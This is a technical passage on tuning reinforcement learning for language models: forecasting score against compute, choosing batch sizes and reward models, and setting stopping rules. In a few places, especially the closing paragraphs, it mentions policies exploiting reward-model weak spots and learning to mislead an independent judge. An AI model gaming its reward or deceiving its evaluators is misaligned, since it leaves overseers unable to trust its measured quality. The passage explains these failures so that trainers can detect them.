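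In each of these cases, the labels have to cover the tasks the policy will be given, because Hou and colleagues found that step labels for mathematics transferred poorly to other work. Planning puzzles can broaden this coverage. Pisano and Navigli generated almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. A planning program computed the best solution and graded each move: 0 for an impossible move, 0.25 for one that makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 for one that must be undone, 0.75 for a valid detour and 1 for an optimal move. This needs no GPUs or language-model sampling. Adding these labels to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved process reward models in mathematics and especially in other domains.

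Open-ended requests have no such program. A list of career ideas has no right answer for continuations to reach, and a learned reward model that scored the continuations would pass its own errors into every step label. People could label the parts of a response, but in a list of five independent ideas, one bad idea does little damage to the others. For ordinary chat, the money is better spent on comparisons of complete responses.

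## How can a team find its own best settings from small runs?

The best group size, reward model and training length depend on the starting policy and the tasks, so a team can't simply copy them from a paper. It can compare settings in pilot runs that use a small part of the budget, but the best setting in a short run may not be the best in a long one.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) developed a way to forecast long runs from shorter ones, using more than 400,000 GPU hours of experiments. Most of these experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a checker supplying the reward. The resulting training recipe is called ScaleRL.

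### The curve of score against compute

Every 100 training steps, the policy answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. Khatri and colleagues plotted the average pass rate against the GPU hours used so far, C, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the amount of compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain. B is the efficiency, which sets how steeply the curve rises. At twice the midpoint, a run with B = 1 has made 67 per cent of its gain and a run with B = 2 has made 80 per cent.

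Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run, then let the run continue to check the forecast. They used 8,000 GPU hours to predict the score at 16,000, and 50,000 to predict the score at 100,000. The fits leave out the first 1,500 hours, about one pass through the problems, because early scores often don't follow the curve. In the longest run, a fit to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same first half, which would mean the policy eventually solves every problem.

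These forecasts covered a doubling of compute, but most of the gain came before they began. By the fitted parameters, the longest run had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. The standard 16,000-hour run had made 90 per cent when its forecast began. The results therefore show that the method can predict where a flattening curve will level off, which is easier than predicting the ceiling of a curve that is still climbing steeply.

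### When the slower setting wins

Khatri and colleagues published fitted parameters for two batch sizes. With 768 responses per step, the ceiling was 0.610, the midpoint was 2,542 GPU hours and B was 1.92. With 2,048 responses, the ceiling was 0.645, the midpoint was 10,909 hours and B was 1.70. The table shows the pass rates that these parameters imply if both runs start at 30 per cent.

| GPU hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
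|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 60.8% | 59.7% |
| 38,000 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 64,000 | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

The small batch leads by 15 points at 8,000 hours but falls behind at about 38,000. It would fall behind at about 45,000 hours if the starting pass rate were 20 per cent, and at about 30,000 if it were 40 per cent.

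Uncertainty about the ceiling matters more. Three repeats of the same ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues use an error margin of 0.02. If the large batch's ceiling were 0.625 and nothing else changed, the large batch would overtake the small one at about 64,000 hours. If the ceiling were 0.665, it would do so at about 29,000. A team with 10,000 hours should therefore choose the small batch, and a team with 100,000 should choose the large one. At 40,000 hours, the choice hardly matters.

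Longer responses had a similar effect. Raising the response limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 lifted the ceiling to 0.645 but moved the midpoint to 11,272 hours. Changing the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch at 768 made little difference, and the ceilings stayed between 0.585 and 0.610. When two ceilings are within the margin of each other, Khatri and colleagues refit both curves with a shared ceiling and prefer the setting with the higher B.

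They also saved compute by working in stages. They first tested single changes in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU hours, or about two days on their 80 GPUs. They then combined the best choices and removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU hours. Some effects depended on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the policy's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the first stage, but made little difference to the same 8B model in the finished recipe.

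### How early can a forecast start?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They trained one 14B policy on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, using checkable rewards. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so those steps could not show which run was approaching a ceiling. By step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run had stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run had begun to level off. Forecasts were also much more accurate on mathematics tests than on coding and planning.

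Forecasting from earlier in a run is even harder. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and tested how well various methods could predict each run from its first 20 per cent. They scored the methods on a scale where 0 means no improvement on assuming that the last value will continue, and 1 means a perfect forecast. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, but only 0.13 on reinforcement learning rewards. The best language model, which also read the run's settings and code, scored 0.43 on the rewards. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance, so even runs that start well need monitoring.

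Records of earlier runs can help a team predict the results of new ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a formula that predicted the reward of each of 36 reinforcement learning runs from the other 35, with a typical error of about 0.02. The formula's inputs were the starting model's size and amount of pretraining, so it would not predict the effect of a new reward model.

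The check that uses the least compute needs no training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests measuring how often at least one of k answers from the starting model is correct, as a sign of whether reinforcement learning is likely to help.

### Making pilots comparable

A comparison of group sizes also changes the batch size, and a constant learning rate would put the larger group at a disadvantage. The square-root rule from the *IsoCompute Playbook* is

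learning rate = 10⁻⁶ × √(batch size / 1,024).

This gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 256 responses and 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ for 8,192. A team would first find its own best rate at one batch size, then put that rate and batch size into the formula.

Pilot runs also need stable entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choice of next token is. On easy problems, entropy can collapse, so the policy stops trying different answers. On hard ones, it can rise sharply along with response length. The *IsoCompute Playbook* used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on easy problems, and removed both on hard or mixed ones. However, stable entropy doesn't identify the better setting. Khatri and colleagues compared two batch sizes with nearly the same entropy at each step, and the larger batch did better on outside tests.

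Truncation is another warning sign. In runs with batches of 768, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15 per cent of responses hit the length limit. In stable ScaleRL runs with the 8B policy, the truncated share stayed below 5 per cent for most of training.

A team should score every pilot run on the same held-out prompts, drawn from the same source as the training prompts. It should also score each run on some outside tests, because Khatri and colleagues saw small-batch runs stop improving on outside tests while their held-out scores were still rising.

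Detecting small differences between settings requires repeated runs with different random seeds. If repeats of one setting have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two settings with k runs each has a standard error of √(2/k) points. That is 1.4 points with one run each, 0.8 with three and 0.5 with eight, so a team needs about eight runs per setting to establish a one-point difference. If that takes too much compute, the team can treat the settings as equal and choose the one that uses less compute.

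### Choosing a reward model

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of labelled pairs takes little compute, but the score may not predict which policy will be best. The correlation between the score and policy quality varies widely between studies.

| Study | Test of the reward model | Used for | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
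| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on recent human preferences | DPO | 0.77 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy of a judge's verdicts | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8B model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each one in turn as the gold reward model and the others as imperfect substitutes, then measured how much of the possible gain in gold reward came from training on each substitute. If training on the gold model raises gold reward by 2 and training on a substitute raises it by 1.2, the substitute scores 0.6. Substitutes with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

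In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same 8B policy with each of nine public reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies' answers. The policy trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model was rated lowest. Its rating was slightly below the original policy's, although that difference was within the margin of error. Among these strong reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

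Accuracy on 16,038 comparisons from a public chatbot site predicted the ranking much better. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. A team should therefore look for a reward model without serious weak spots, since a policy can exploit any of them. These figures come from only nine reward models and from DPO training on a fixed set of responses, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit errors than PPO does.

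For judges that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark for a score that checks the reasoning as well as the verdict. The judges' verdict accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, too close to tell the judges apart. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) instead weights each mistake by how much it is expected to harm training. The weighted score usually predicts policy quality better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

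Raychev and colleagues found that their most accurate judge checkpoint did not train the best policy. They cite the studies by Wen and Frick, and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, as earlier evidence that accuracy can be a poor guide to training. Testing on more benchmarks adds little, because Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between the scores of 17 reward models on five static tests.

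Wen and colleagues' results suggest how to build a better test set. For PPO, accuracy on the test set predicted the outcome best when each pair compared a good response with a middling one, probably because the policy soon stops producing bad ones during training. Sampling the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction.

The policy's own responses are more useful for a Best-of-N test, which can reveal overoptimisation before any training. The policy writes, say, 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model and an independent judge score them all. The team then plots the judge's score for the reward model's favourite among 1, 2, 4 and up to 32 responses. Choosing the best of N moves the policy by a KL divergence of

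log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 2.5 for 32 responses.

A team can compute the whole curve of score against number of responses from a single sample of responses. Suppose the reward model ranks four responses from worst to best, and the judge scores them 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 in that order. If the reward model picks its favourite from every possible subset of a given size, the picks average 0.45 for one response, 0.53 for two, 0.48 for three and 0.40 for four. Frick and colleagues saw the same rise and then fall with many reward models on a coding test.

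Best-of-N curves are best used to eliminate reward models, because even with a good curve, PPO may turn only part of the improvement into a better policy. The team can then train a short run with each of the two or three reward models that remain. All the runs should start from the same policy and use the same prompts, and people or the independent judge should compare the results. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation can matter more than its benchmark score, so the team should also check whether responses keep getting longer.

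### Stopping before the answers get worse

Forecasts are least reliable for ordinary RLHF, because nearly all the fitted curves come from runs with verifiable rewards. Overoptimising a learned reward model can make true quality decline, which the S-shaped curve can't represent because it only rises and then levels off.

A pilot could end before the gold reward starts to fall. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward rises from 1.00 to 1.31 as d, the square root of the KL divergence, goes from 1 to 2. It peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls to 0.62 by d = 6, so a pilot that ended at d = 2 would show only improvement. The best stopping point may also differ between small and large policies, since Raychev and colleagues' largest policy peaked earliest with a reasoning judge.

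A team therefore needs an independent judge throughout the full run as well as in the pilots. The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and learn from different preference data, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes. One workable rule is:

1. Every 50 steps, have the policy answer the same 500 held-out prompts.
2. Ask the judge to compare these answers with those from the best checkpoint so far, in both orders.
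3. Replace the best checkpoint if the new one wins more than 54 per cent of the comparisons.
4. Stop if the new checkpoint wins less than 46 per cent twice in a row, or if five checks pass without a new best.

With 500 prompts, the win rate in an even contest has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so both limits are about two standard errors from 50 per cent. Slow progress still counts because the best checkpoint stays in place until another clearly beats it. A win rate of 46 per cent corresponds to a loss of 28 Elo points, far less than the fall of about 300 in Raychev and colleagues' run with a 4B reasoning judge. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and a team with noisier comparisons should use more prompts.

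Repeated checks on the same prompts favour checkpoints that scored well on them by chance, so the final comparison with the starting policy should use new prompts. People should judge at least part of that comparison, because a policy can learn to mislead the independent judge too, as happened in the experiments with reasoning judges at Meta and Yale.
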